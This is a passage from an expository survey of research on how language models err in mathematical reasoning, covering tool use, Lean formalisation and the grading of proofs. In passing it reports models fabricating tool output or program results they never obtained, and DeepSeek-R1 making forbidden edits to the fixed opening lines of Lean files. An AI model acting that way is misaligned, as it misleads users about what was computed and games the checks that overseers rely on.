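Running the model several times may not expose a wrong translation either, because every run may make the same mistake. In one task from *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a coding agent had to remove an unwanted data conversion from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Claude understood the task as adding a warning while keeping the conversion, and it submitted a wrong solution in all five runs. GPT-5 made the same mistake in five submissions.

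When a model reviews its own translation of a problem, it can make the translation worse. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models that translated logic problems, planning problems and constraint problems such as scheduling into formal languages for solvers. When a model reviewed and rewrote its own work, it broke 11.8 per cent of the translations that had been correct. The researchers then replaced the self-review with fixed checks, such as whether the code declares as many objects as the problem mentions, and kept a rewrite only if it reduced the number of detected errors. With this method, only 1.3 per cent of the correct translations were broken, and accuracy was 8.7 points higher than with self-review. A translation can still pass every check and be wrong, because the checks cover only certain kinds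 of mismatch.

### Correct output that the model does not use

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, describe a model that had to find the smallest distance a from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9 and report a². With u = x², the squared distance is

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81,

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's program returned 17, but its own reasoning had given 18, and it answered 18.

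Such cases made up at least 15 per cent of the wrong answers for each of four models on each of four sets of problems. A language model did the counting, so the figure is approximate. The model should not accept every output, because the program may be wrong too. Xu and colleagues therefore used token probabilities to estimate how confident the model was in its code. They told the model to accept the result if this estimate was above a threshold and to reconsider if it was below. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points in eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The four models with 7 billion parameters gained most on Minerva, one of the five test sets, so the gain may be smaller on other problems. The method would also miss a wrong translation into code if the model's confidence was above the threshold.

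Models seem much less likely to invent a tool's output when the tool explicitly reports an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models 1,024 tasks in which a tool always returned unusable data. When the tool reported an error, the models never claimed a value that the tool had not returned. When it reported success but returned unusable data, such as an empty or truncated value, the models claimed a value it had not returned up to 45.3 per cent of the time.

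A model can also write a program and, without running it, show an "output" as if it had. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) mentions two conversations in which a model did this with Python code.

### Finite checks in place of proofs

Sometimes the program is right and the model reads its output correctly, but the conclusion covers more cases than the output does. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this "tool-induced myopia", because the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

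In one of their examples, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script over a range of starting numbers and found the sets that begin with 1, 2 and 6. It wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". These are the only solutions, but the search could not rule out others beyond its range.

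A short argument closes the gap. Call the smallest number n. Each product is at least n(n + 1), so two of them add up to at least 2n(n + 1), while the third is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). A solution therefore requires

2n(n + 1) ≤ (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² − 7n − 20 ≤ 0,

which is false for every n above 9. With this bound, a script that checks n = 1 to 9 completes the proof.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems. They used GPT-5 to select problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 also judged the solutions, but only those with a correct final answer. It counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and it compared each model's solution with the interpreter to its solution without it.

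| Model | Accuracy, without → with tool | Reference steps missing, without → with tool | Comparisons won with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% |
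| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 47.6% |

With the tool, the models gave more correct answers but left out slightly more of the reasoning. Arithmetic and algebra errors became rarer, while errors of logic, unjustified assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all models. The more often a model called the tool, the worse its solutions generally were compared with those it wrote without the tool.

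The tool's effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini account for more than four-fifths of the total gain in accuracy, while the other five models gained only 1.3 points on average. Those two were also the only models that won more comparisons with the tool than without it, so the models that benefited most were not the ones whose reasoning suffered most in the comparisons. However, a process reward model rated the steps of Claude's solutions much lower with the tool (57.8 per cent) than without it (77.9 per cent).

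GPT-5 may have been a biased judge, especially as it was also one of the models tested. A preference for its own style should mostly cancel out, because each comparison is between two solutions by the same model, but a preference for solutions that look like traditional proofs would still bias the comparison against valid computer searches.

The count of missing steps has a similar weakness, since a correct solution that takes a different route from the reference appears to have gaps. Even without the tool, solutions with correct answers lacked 46 per cent of the reference steps. With the tool, the models also solved some problems that they could not solve without it. If those problems are harder, they could account for part of the 2.6-point increase.

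The researchers also read some of the solutions themselves. For each model, they chose the ten solutions with correct answers that looked most suspicious on the automatic measures. They found the fault in 38 of the 70 (54.3 per cent). This confirms that the fault exists, but it does not show how common it is, because the sample contains only the most suspicious cases. Even in this sample, the automatic measures were wrong almost half the time.

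### Training a model to use code as support

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. One was an instruction to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solutions under the instruction. To make the rejected ones, it rewrote passages so that they relied too heavily on the code's output. Both solutions in a pair reached the same correct answer.

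| GPT-4.1 with the tool | Accuracy | Reference steps missing | Comparisons won against the original | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0% | 49.9% | n/a | 85.9% |
| With the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| After training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

Training worked better than the instruction, which lowered accuracy. But training raised accuracy by only six problems in 1,000, and the process reward model's step score fell. The prompt for the rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model may have partly learned to avoid these phrases rather than to reason better.

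### Is a missing derivation a fault?

Another example involves a chess piece that moves like a king but can't move within its column. It starts in a corner of a 7 by 7 board and may not visit any cell twice, and the task is to find the largest number of cells it can visit. The model o4-mini gave the correct answer, 43, but to justify the upper limit it only mentioned a counting argument, without spelling it out. The limit holds because every move leads to a neighbouring column, so the piece alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 cells, so it can visit at most 22 cells in the odd ones, and 43 in total.

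Someone who asked only for the number has lost nothing here. The problem Naskręcki wrote for FrontierMath also asked only for a number, and the runs that submitted programs scored higher than those that did not. If a program checks every possible case, its output justifies the answer, and it would be unfair to mark the solution down for lacking a more elegant argument.

A program that checks only some of the cases gives weaker support for an answer, which may be wrong. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41². A model that stopped at 39 could wrongly conclude that the formula always gives a prime. It can avoid this error by stating how far it checked. "I found three sets among the starting numbers up to 1,000" is a useful answer even without a proof, but the model would need one to claim that "these are the only three".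 The measures in the study count a missing step the same whether or not the model admits that it is missing.

### What happens to the failures of prose

Moving the calculation into a program removes most slips in arithmetic and copying, but the code itself can still contain execution errors. The loop in the domino program, for example, stopped one step early, so the program printed 153 instead of 571.

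A skipped calculation is also easier to spot in code than in prose, where a model can write "continuing in this way" and then state a result. A loop runs to its limit however tedious the work is, so to skip steps the model has to write a lower limit or type in the answer, and a reader can see either change in the code. The reader also needs the interpreter's actual output, since the model may have made up the output it displays.

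Writing a program instead of prose does not correct false premises. A program that assumes the fourfold growth from the domino example prints 656 without any warning. A program also runs without warning when the model misremembers a value and enters it as a constant.

A program can make some premises easy to test. If a model assumes that widening a board from 3 by 2 to 3 by 4 multiplies the number of domino tilings by four, it will predict 12 tilings for the larger board, because the smaller one has 3. A program that tries every arrangement would find 11, but it exposes the error only if the model runs it. Other premises can't be tested this way. The false claim in First Proof that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field concerns infinitely many quantities, so a program that computes finitely many of them cannot settle it.

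## When a computer checks every step of the proof

A computer can check a proof even when the proof covers infinitely many cases. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user first writes the theorem as a formal statement, with every definition and condition spelled out. The user then builds the proof from commands called tactics. Lean tracks the available facts and the remaining goals, and each tactic changes them, for instance by splitting one goal into two easier ones.

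A tactic can be a complicated program with bugs. These bugs normally do no harm, because Lean turns the finished proof into elementary steps, and its kernel, a much smaller program, checks each step against the rules of logic. The user therefore has to trust the kernel but not the tactics.

Proofs can also build on theorems that other people have proved, such as those in Mathlib. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mathlib had more than 1.7 million lines of code by over 550 contributors. If a step has not been proved yet, a user can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so the user can write an outline first and fill in the steps later.

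### What happens to "by a well-known theorem"

Suppose a prose proof about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on contains the sentence "m divides n, so by a well-known theorem m is at most n". In Lean, this could become:

```
theorem bound (m n : Nat) (hpos : 0 < n) (hdvd : m ∣ n) : m ≤ n :=
  Nat.le_of_dvd hpos hdvd
```

The first line is the formal statement. It assumes that n is positive and that m divides n, labels these assumptions `hpos` and `hdvd`, and gives the conclusion m ≤ n. The second line is the proof, which names a library theorem and supplies the two facts the theorem requires.

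The prose sentence left out the condition that n is positive. The theorem in Lean's library file on divisibility, *Init.Data.Nat.Dvd*, requires a proof of this condition, because every number divides 0 and the theorem would otherwise imply that 5 is at most 0. If the user deletes `hpos` from both lines, Lean reports an error because the code then supplies only a proof that m divides n.

A model might instead write `Nat.le_of_divides`, a plausible name that I made up for this example. Lean would stop with an unknown-name error, whereas a reader has to search the literature to expose an invented citation in prose. The error does not prove that the theorem is missing from the library, because it also appears when a user leaves out the first part of a real name or forgets to load the file that contains it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *About* page for this error.

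Lean thus enforces all four conditions for a legitimate appeal to a known result. The theorem must exist in the library, match the claim, have its assumptions satisfied, and have a proof that does not depend on the new theorem. DeepSeek-R1, writing in prose, justified a step in one of the FATE problems with "This is a theorem", but the supposed theorem was equivalent to the problem itself. Lean would have required the model to name a proved theorem, prove the claim, or leave a visible gap.

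### Invented names and unfinished proofs

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate exercises and half from doctoral qualifying exams. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 16 per cent of the undergraduate problems and 5 per cent of the doctoral ones within eight attempts. Its single attempts at the undergraduate problems succeeded 6.5 per cent of the time. If those problems had all been equally hard, eight independent attempts would have solved about 42 per cent of them, so GPT-5.5 must have succeeded repeatedly on a few and failed consistently on most.

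Pu and colleagues sampled failed attempts by three models and found that the main errors were wrong library names and incomplete proofs. The models invented some of the names by analogy with Mathlib's naming conventions, while others were the names of real theorems with the first part missing. Type errors were also common, such as confusing ordinary real numbers with the type Lean uses for sizes that may be infinite.

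Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed in a different way on the harder problems, where 80 of its sampled failures were incomplete proofs. In some incomplete proofs, a model wrote `sorry` to skip a difficult step, which at least marks the gap. In others, it used a tactic too weak for the step, such as one for linear inequalities on a nonlinear inequality, and the goal remained open. Because the category covers both cases, the count does not show how often Gemini marked its proofs as unfinished.

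### Correct in prose, wrong in Lean

Most models in these tests first wrote an informal proof in their chain of thought and then translated it into Lean. Jiang and colleagues compared the two stages on 200 problems in abstract and commutative algebra. Half come from FATE-H, which is at the level of honours or graduate courses, and half from FATE-X, which is at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. Mathematicians graded one informal proof per problem, while the Lean score counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts passed.

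| Model | FATE-H, informal | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, informal | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra, who had two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73 per cent of the FATE-H problems and 21 per cent of the FATE-X problems in prose. DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs were therefore about as good as theirs, yet none of its Lean proofs passed. The gap was similar on MA-ProofBench. GLM-5.1 wrote correct informal proofs for 90 of the 100 easier problems and for 75 of the harder ones, but in Lean, with 32 attempts at each problem, it solved only one of the easier problems and none of the harder ones. GPT-5.5 graded the informal proofs, so those grades are less reliable than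 the expert grades in FATE.

To find out what went wrong in translation, Jiang and colleagues examined Lean attempts on FATE-H that followed a correct informal proof. One attempt could contain several errors:

| Error in the Lean attempt | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused library theorems and definitions | 35 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
| Misuse of Lean's syntax, types or proof commands | 36 of 39 | 70 of 71 |
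| Forbidden changes to the opening lines of the file | Not applicable | 63 of 71 |
| Gaps, repetition, unmatched brackets and similar faults | 19 of 39 | 18 of 71 |
| Departure from the model's own informal argument | 3 of 39 | 0 of 71 |

These results suggest that the models struggled mainly to express the mathematics in Lean. A low Lean score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot find a proof, since a misspelled name causes a failure just as a false theorem does. Having to write Lean code may also have made the informal reasoning worse. On FATE-X, DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct informal proofs for 43 per cent of the problems when it had to write only prose, and for 33 per cent when it also had to produce Lean code.

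Models rarely departed from a correct argument, but one case shows how it can happen. The problem was to prove that the sine of 1° is algebraic, meaning that it is a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 first gave a correct argument in prose. Let z = e^(iπ/180). Then z³⁶⁰ = 1, so z is algebraic, and

sin 1° = (z − 1/z)/(2i).

Sums, products and quotients of algebraic numbers are algebraic, so the sine is too. But in Lean, the model dropped this argument and tried to apply a theorem that requires the real numbers to be a finite-dimensional space over the rationals. They are not, since otherwise every real number, including π, would be algebraic. This is plan abandonment followed by a misapplied theorem. In prose, the second argument might have passed as a technical detail, but Lean rejected it.

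Translating a proof into Lean can also expose an error in the informal version. While counting the elements of a group with 1,785 elements, DeepSeek-R1 left out those whose order is a composite number. It found the omission when it tried to write a precise Lean definition of the set it was counting, and then corrected the formula.

In both studies, models mostly had to write an entire proof in one reply. MA-ProofBench also limited each reply to 32,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that wrote long informal proofs first. Agents that can read Lean's error messages and try again are much more likely to succeed. By September 2026, an OpenAI model could formalise even the Navier–Stokes proof.

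### Proofs that may contain assumptions

A finished Lean proof must justify every step, so a pass or fail result does not show how much of an incomplete argument a model managed to derive. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) measured this in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, using a plain-text proof format of their own. They gave five models 100 pairs of short programs in each of two small languages and asked the models to prove that the programs in each pair do the same thing. A proof divides the two programs into matching pieces and states what holds before and after each piece. The model can either derive these claims from a set of rules or mark them as assumptions for an automatic solver to check.

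One pair of programs computes a row of pixels in a picture of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. The first program resets the variables x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, while the second resets them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its prose argument assumed that x and y match in both programs whenever the outer loop begins a new pass. In a test run, x was 0 in the first program and 5 in the second at that point. To write a proof that a computer could check, the model had to specify which conditions are true there. It eventually gave separate conditions for the first pixel, the time between pixels and the end of the row, and the proof passed the check.

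In free-form prose, the models gave the right verdict in 906 of 1,000 cases, but all the pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 1,000. Only 564 of the models' first proofs passed the checker. When the models could refine their assumptions and revise their proofs using its error reports, the number rose to 797.

The solver refuted 11.8 per cent of the assumed claims about loops and 5.3 per cent of those about code without loops. This is probably because a claim about a loop has to remain true however many times the loop runs. The solver followed each loop for only a limited number of passes, so it may have missed some false claims.

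The models differed widely in how much they derived rather than assumed. On the 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna produced accepted proofs, assumptions covered 6.61 per cent of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.62 per cent in Luna's. Sol derived everything in 93 of these proofs, and Luna did so in two. Of Luna's 81 accepted first proofs, 38 derived nothing. Such proofs could pass because Wang and colleagues had kept only pairs whose equivalence the solver could confirm, so a model could assume the whole conclusion and the solver would still confirm it. A pass therefore shows that the argument holds up under the solver's checks, but the model may not have worked it out.

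Correct assumptions did not guarantee a valid proof either. In 23 of the 161 first responses in which all of Luna's assumed claims passed, the solver refuted a step meant to connect two claims. Usually, the proof did not establish enough about one piece of the program to support the next. The smoothing proofs in First Proof had a similar gap, but an expert had to find it by careful reading.

### What a passed check does not settle

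A valid proof of a formal statement is of little use if the statement does not express what its author meant. Suppose a user enters the domino example's recurrence and its two starting values in Lean, then proves that f(10) = 571. This theorem is about the sequence, not about dominoes. To connect the two, the user would have to define boards and tilings and prove that the number of tilings follows the recurrence. If the user had mistyped f(0) = 1 as f(0) = 0, Lean would have accepted a proof that f(10) = 627.

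Ordinary mathematical writing also leaves out conditions that readers take for granted. One exam question in MA-ProofBench is to prove that a closed convex set in a certain kind of space contains a point nearest to any given point. The claim is false for the empty set, so the formal version requires the set to be nonempty. To catch mistakes in such translations, Pu and colleagues had three more experts turn each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and kept the statement only if at least two approved.

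A user also needs to know what the proof assumes. Lean lets users add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, shows how a single false axiom leads to a proof that 2 = 5. The theorem that ChatGPT falsely attributed to Guth could have entered a Lean proof as an axiom, and the kernel would have accepted the easy steps that followed from it.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three standard axioms are harmless, but the entry `sorryAx` means the proof has a gap somewhere. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, users need this list because the check marks beside a theorem in the editor can appear even if an earlier theorem it relies on contains `sorry`.

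The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with potentially malicious code and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then checks whether the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels, so that a bug in one of them is unlikely to let a false proof through. A mistake in the trusted file would still go undetected.

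The table below compares checked proofs with prose and programs. For programs, the possible errors include treating a finite check as a general proof.

| Method | Where errors enter | Do the errors show? | What a successful output warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Any calculation, inference, premise or citation, or a plan that the model drops | Only if a reader or a separate checker finds them | Nothing by itself, since a finished answer may rest on invalid steps |
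| Program | The translation into code, the values entered, or the conclusion drawn from the output | Crashes do, but a program that solves the wrong problem can produce a normal-looking result | That this code gives this output for this input |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement, its definitions or any added axioms | Invalid steps and unknown names cause errors, and a list of axioms reveals gaps and added assumptions, but a mistranslated statement gives no warning | That the formal statement follows from the listed axioms, provided that the checking software works correctly |

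## How these failures are detected and counted

Lean stops at the step where a formal proof fails, but with a prose solution, someone has to decide what to check and what counts as an error. Checking only the final answer against a key misses faulty solutions that end correctly, such as the Putnam shortcuts, and many proof problems have no final answer. High scores also leave few failures to study. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* that a model scoring 90 per cent on a 30-problem AIME gets only three problems wrong.

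The alternative, process-based evaluation, judges the steps. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic or replaying the tool calls. Where no such check exists, they accept judgments against a written rubric as weaker evidence.

| Method | What it can find | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A wrong final answer | It passes any fault behind a right answer |
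| Expert referees | Invalid steps, gaps, false citations | They are slow, overlook some errors and sometimes disagree |
| List of error types, applied by a person or a model judge | Which kinds of error are common | Some errors fit several types and others fit none |
| Process reward model | Steps that look wrong | It can miss conflicts with assumptions made much earlier |
| Comparison with a reference solution | Missing parts, wrong conclusions | A valid proof by another route can look faulty |

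Phrase searches for unsupported premises and citation checkers are narrower tools, which look for one fault each.

### Reading past the first error

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctoral-level training reviewed 888 proofs written by models. They marked the first fatal error, which breaks the whole argument, and any earlier recoverable errors, which a small correction would repair.

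One model tried to prove that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. In step 5 it mixed up two sign conventions, a recoverable error. By step 9 it had found that only a circle is stationary, meaning that slight changes to the curve that preserve the area leave its length the same to a first approximation. It concluded that the circle is the shortest curve. This error was fatal because, although a shortest curve must be stationary, the model had not proved that a shortest curve exists. A reviewer who stopped at the first error would have recorded only the mixed-up signs.

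The experts could see several models' assessments of each proof while labeling it. They were told not to trust these assessments by default, but the assessments may still have influenced some labels.

### Two lists of proof errors

Guo, Liu and colleagues built RFMDataset, a set of 200 proof problems from middle school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one proof per problem from each of ten models and marked every type of error it found. Kong and colleagues used undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems and assigned each failed proof a single type from their list. They report 94 failed proofs for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and 177 for the smaller open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

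The table matches the two lists approximately. Each percentage is a share of failed proofs. The RFMDataset figures are averages over the ten models, and the last column lists GPT-5.5 first and Intern-S2 second.

| Failure | RFMDataset | AdvancedMathBench |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | Logic violation: a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra (44%) | Computational error (1%, 6%); false mathematical claim (9%, 10%) |
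| Unfinished work, including some abandoned plans | Incomplete proof: an essential part is missing (54%) | Incomplete argument: a case or key derivation is missing (1%, 6%) |
| Unsupported premise | Vague argument: intuition or "obvious" replaces a reason (32%) | Unjustified logical leap (14%, 23%); unjustified assumption: adds a condition that the problem lacks (11%, 9%) |
| Faulty appeal to a known theorem | Hidden assumption: uses a theorem or operation without establishing its conditions (28%) | Theorem misapplication (2%, 1%) |
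| Circular argument | Circular reasoning (5%) | Circular reasoning (4%, 6%) |
| Solving a different problem | Transformation error: proves a weaker or different statement (3%) | Problem misinterpretation (15%, 7%) |
| Arguing for the wrong conclusion | No separate type | Wrong proof intent, such as trying to refute a true statement (29%, 20%) |

Neither list measures plan abandonment well. A finished proof rarely shows whether the model dropped a workable plan, and a proof can be incomplete because the model never had such a plan.

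The lists also have no category for invented sources. AdvancedMathBench's "citation error" means a wrong reference to an earlier step of the same proof. Kong and colleagues also warned in their prompt that using results from research papers would earn a zero grade. The low rate of misapplied theorems is therefore weak evidence about research problems, where models cite papers freely.

A flawed proof can fit two failure types. Asked to prove the triangle inequality, which says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The judge called this circular because that fact often rests on the triangle inequality. The fact is also an unsupported premise, since the model didn't prove it. RFMDataset allows both labels, whereas a single label would leave one fault uncounted. The dataset's percentages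 add up to about 200, an average of about two labels per failed proof.

The two lists also draw the boundaries between categories differently. Kong and colleagues give one example of an incomplete argument that takes limits at certain points without first checking that a function is continuous there. This fits RFMDataset's definition of a hidden assumption equally well. The drop in incomplete proofs from 54 per cent to 1 per cent is therefore a poor measure of progress, even though GPT-5.5 is a much newer model than the ten in RFMDataset.

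### The same proofs under different judges

Guo, Liu and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones on 240 proofs. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The human graders only marked each proof as pass or fail, so this comparison supports the accuracy scores but not the shares of each error type. Where the verdicts differed, Gemini's was usually too strict. It tended to mark a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even correctly, which probably inflates the 54 per cent.

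Other judges gave very different scores. In the 2025 version of the paper, Gemini accepted 32.5 per cent of the proofs by OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 46.5 per cent and Doubao-1.6 accepted 63.5 per cent. But all three judges' scores put the six best models in the same order. A model judge can be useful for ranking models even when its absolute scores are unreliable.

A reference solution might help a judge, for instance by showing that a statement is true when a model tries to refute it. Guo, Liu and colleagues decided against using one because a problem often has several valid proofs. This also made Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' count of missing steps uncertain. Kong and colleagues give the judge that scores their benchmark a reference solution, but instruct it to accept any other valid method.

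They trained this judge on about 2,000 expert reviews and 1,200 repaired proofs. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if every check does. On 94 proofs that were not in its training data, it accepted 79.4 per cent of the valid ones and rejected 85 per cent of the invalid ones. Errors of this size can noticeably shift a benchmark score. The judge accepted 64.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's undergraduate proofs. If the true share of valid proofs is p, the expected share of accepted proofs is

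0.794p + 0.15(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 0.645 gives p ≈ 0.77. The real discrepancy is probably smaller, because Kong and colleagues deliberately chose test proofs that are hard to judge.

### Scoring the steps of a long trace

Process reward models can point to a likely error without a reference solution. Developers can train them on datasets such as PRM800K, which labels the steps of many solutions as correct or incorrect.

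Early in 2025, models that check reasoning for errors performed poorly on long traces. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided 1,236 chains of thought into about 16 sections each and had people mark the faulty ones. The traces covered mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. On average, the best of six process reward models found 30 per cent of the faulty sections, and 35 per cent of the sections it flagged were faulty. A version with ten times as many parameters did slightly worse. Among general language models, GPT-4 Turbo did best. It found 57 per cent of the faulty sections, and 37 per cent of the sections it flagged were faulty.

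The researchers flagged every section that a process reward model scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and these models may have done better with a different cutoff. But the general models had no such cutoff and also struggled, especially with longer traces.

Most models recognised calculation errors more easily than strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 out of 100 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors, using a measure that combines precision and recall. A count based on such a detector will therefore make calculation errors look more common, relative to strategy errors, than they are. These models are now old, but the process reward model in ARBOR's 2026 test on puzzles also did poorly.

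### Can models find the errors that referees found?

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a test from the referee reports on First Proof's second batch. They left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. From the rest, they kept only solutions that every referee had rated essentially flawless or every referee had sent back for major revisions. This left 16 of the 39 solutions, 3 correct and 13 flawed. GPT-5.5 then merged the referees' comments into 24 distinct errors, each with the faulty passage and a description. The referees agreed on the verdict for each proof, but some of the errors may come from only one referee.

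The paper's method gives a prose proof some of the structure of a formal one:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. Modules may rely on one another, but not in a circle.
2. The model checks each module separately, on the assumption that the modules it relies on are correct.
3. A final step combines the reports and drops objections that are too minor to matter.

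In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The mismatch is much easier to notice when the two statements are side by side than when they are far apart in a long proof.

With this method, GPT-5.5 found 66 per cent of the errors the referees had identified in a single run, and 77 per cent of its objections matched a listed error. When it read the whole proof at once, it found 54 per cent of the errors, and 76 per cent of its objections matched. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found to 71 per cent with this method but hardly changed it for whole-proof reading. The single-run difference is about three errors out of 24, so its size is very uncertain. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors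 and decided which objections matched it, which could favour objections phrased in its own way. Referees can also overlook errors, so some of the unmatched objections may have been correct.

Errors are harder to detect in longer texts. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40 per cent of these with either method, even after eight runs.

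Kong and colleagues provide a larger sample of 888 reviewed proofs. The models judged whether each proof was valid and explained why, without a reference solution.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when the explanation counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
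| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

The last column is an average score, not a share of proofs. A rejection earns between half credit, for a poor explanation, and full credit, for finding all the relevant errors. Dividing this score by the rejection rate gives the average credit per rejection, which is 0.75 for GPT-5.5 and 0.92 for Claude. Claude accepted most of the flawed proofs, but when it rejected one, it usually gave the right reason. GPT-5.5 rejected far more flawed proofs but also rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict about a routine omission or a harmless choice of notation.

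The benchmark counts a proof as invalid even if its only fault is recoverable. A model that accepts a good proof with a small notation slip therefore gets the same mark as one that accepts a broken argument, so the table probably overstates how often models miss serious errors.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10 per cent of the steps in a set of solutions are faulty. A detector catches 80 per cent of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 170 flags are right. Someone who took the flags as a count of errors would report an error rate of 17 per cent instead of 10.

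The same detector looks better or worse depending on how common errors are:

| Faulty steps | Correct flags per 1,000 steps | False flags per 1,000 steps | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

A checker's precision on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. Of the 16 First Proof solutions in Barkallah and colleagues' test, 13 were flawed. On a set of mostly correct proofs, a larger share of the same checker's objections would probably be false.

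Running a detector several times and keeping every flag finds more errors but adds false alarms. If eight runs of the detector above were independent, they would catch nearly every faulty step but also flag 57 per cent of the sound ones, since 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. Only about 16 per cent of the flags would be correct. Real runs are far from independent, as the small gain from 66 to 71 per cent shows, so repetition finds fewer additional errors and adds fewer false alarms than this calculation predicts.

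### Errors per step, per proof or per failed proof

Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps contain an error, and the steps come from 50 proofs of 20 steps each. The error rate is 10 per cent per step, but the share of proofs with an error depends on how the errors are spread. If they occur independently, about 88 per cent of the proofs would contain at least one, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. If all 100 are in ten proofs, the share would be 20 per cent.

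A rate per step is useful for comparing solutions of different lengths, although it depends on how finely someone divides the text. Anyone relying on a proof needs the rate per proof, because one fatal error invalidates it. The share of failed proofs with each type of failure helps developers decide what to fix first, but it can be misleading when used to compare models.

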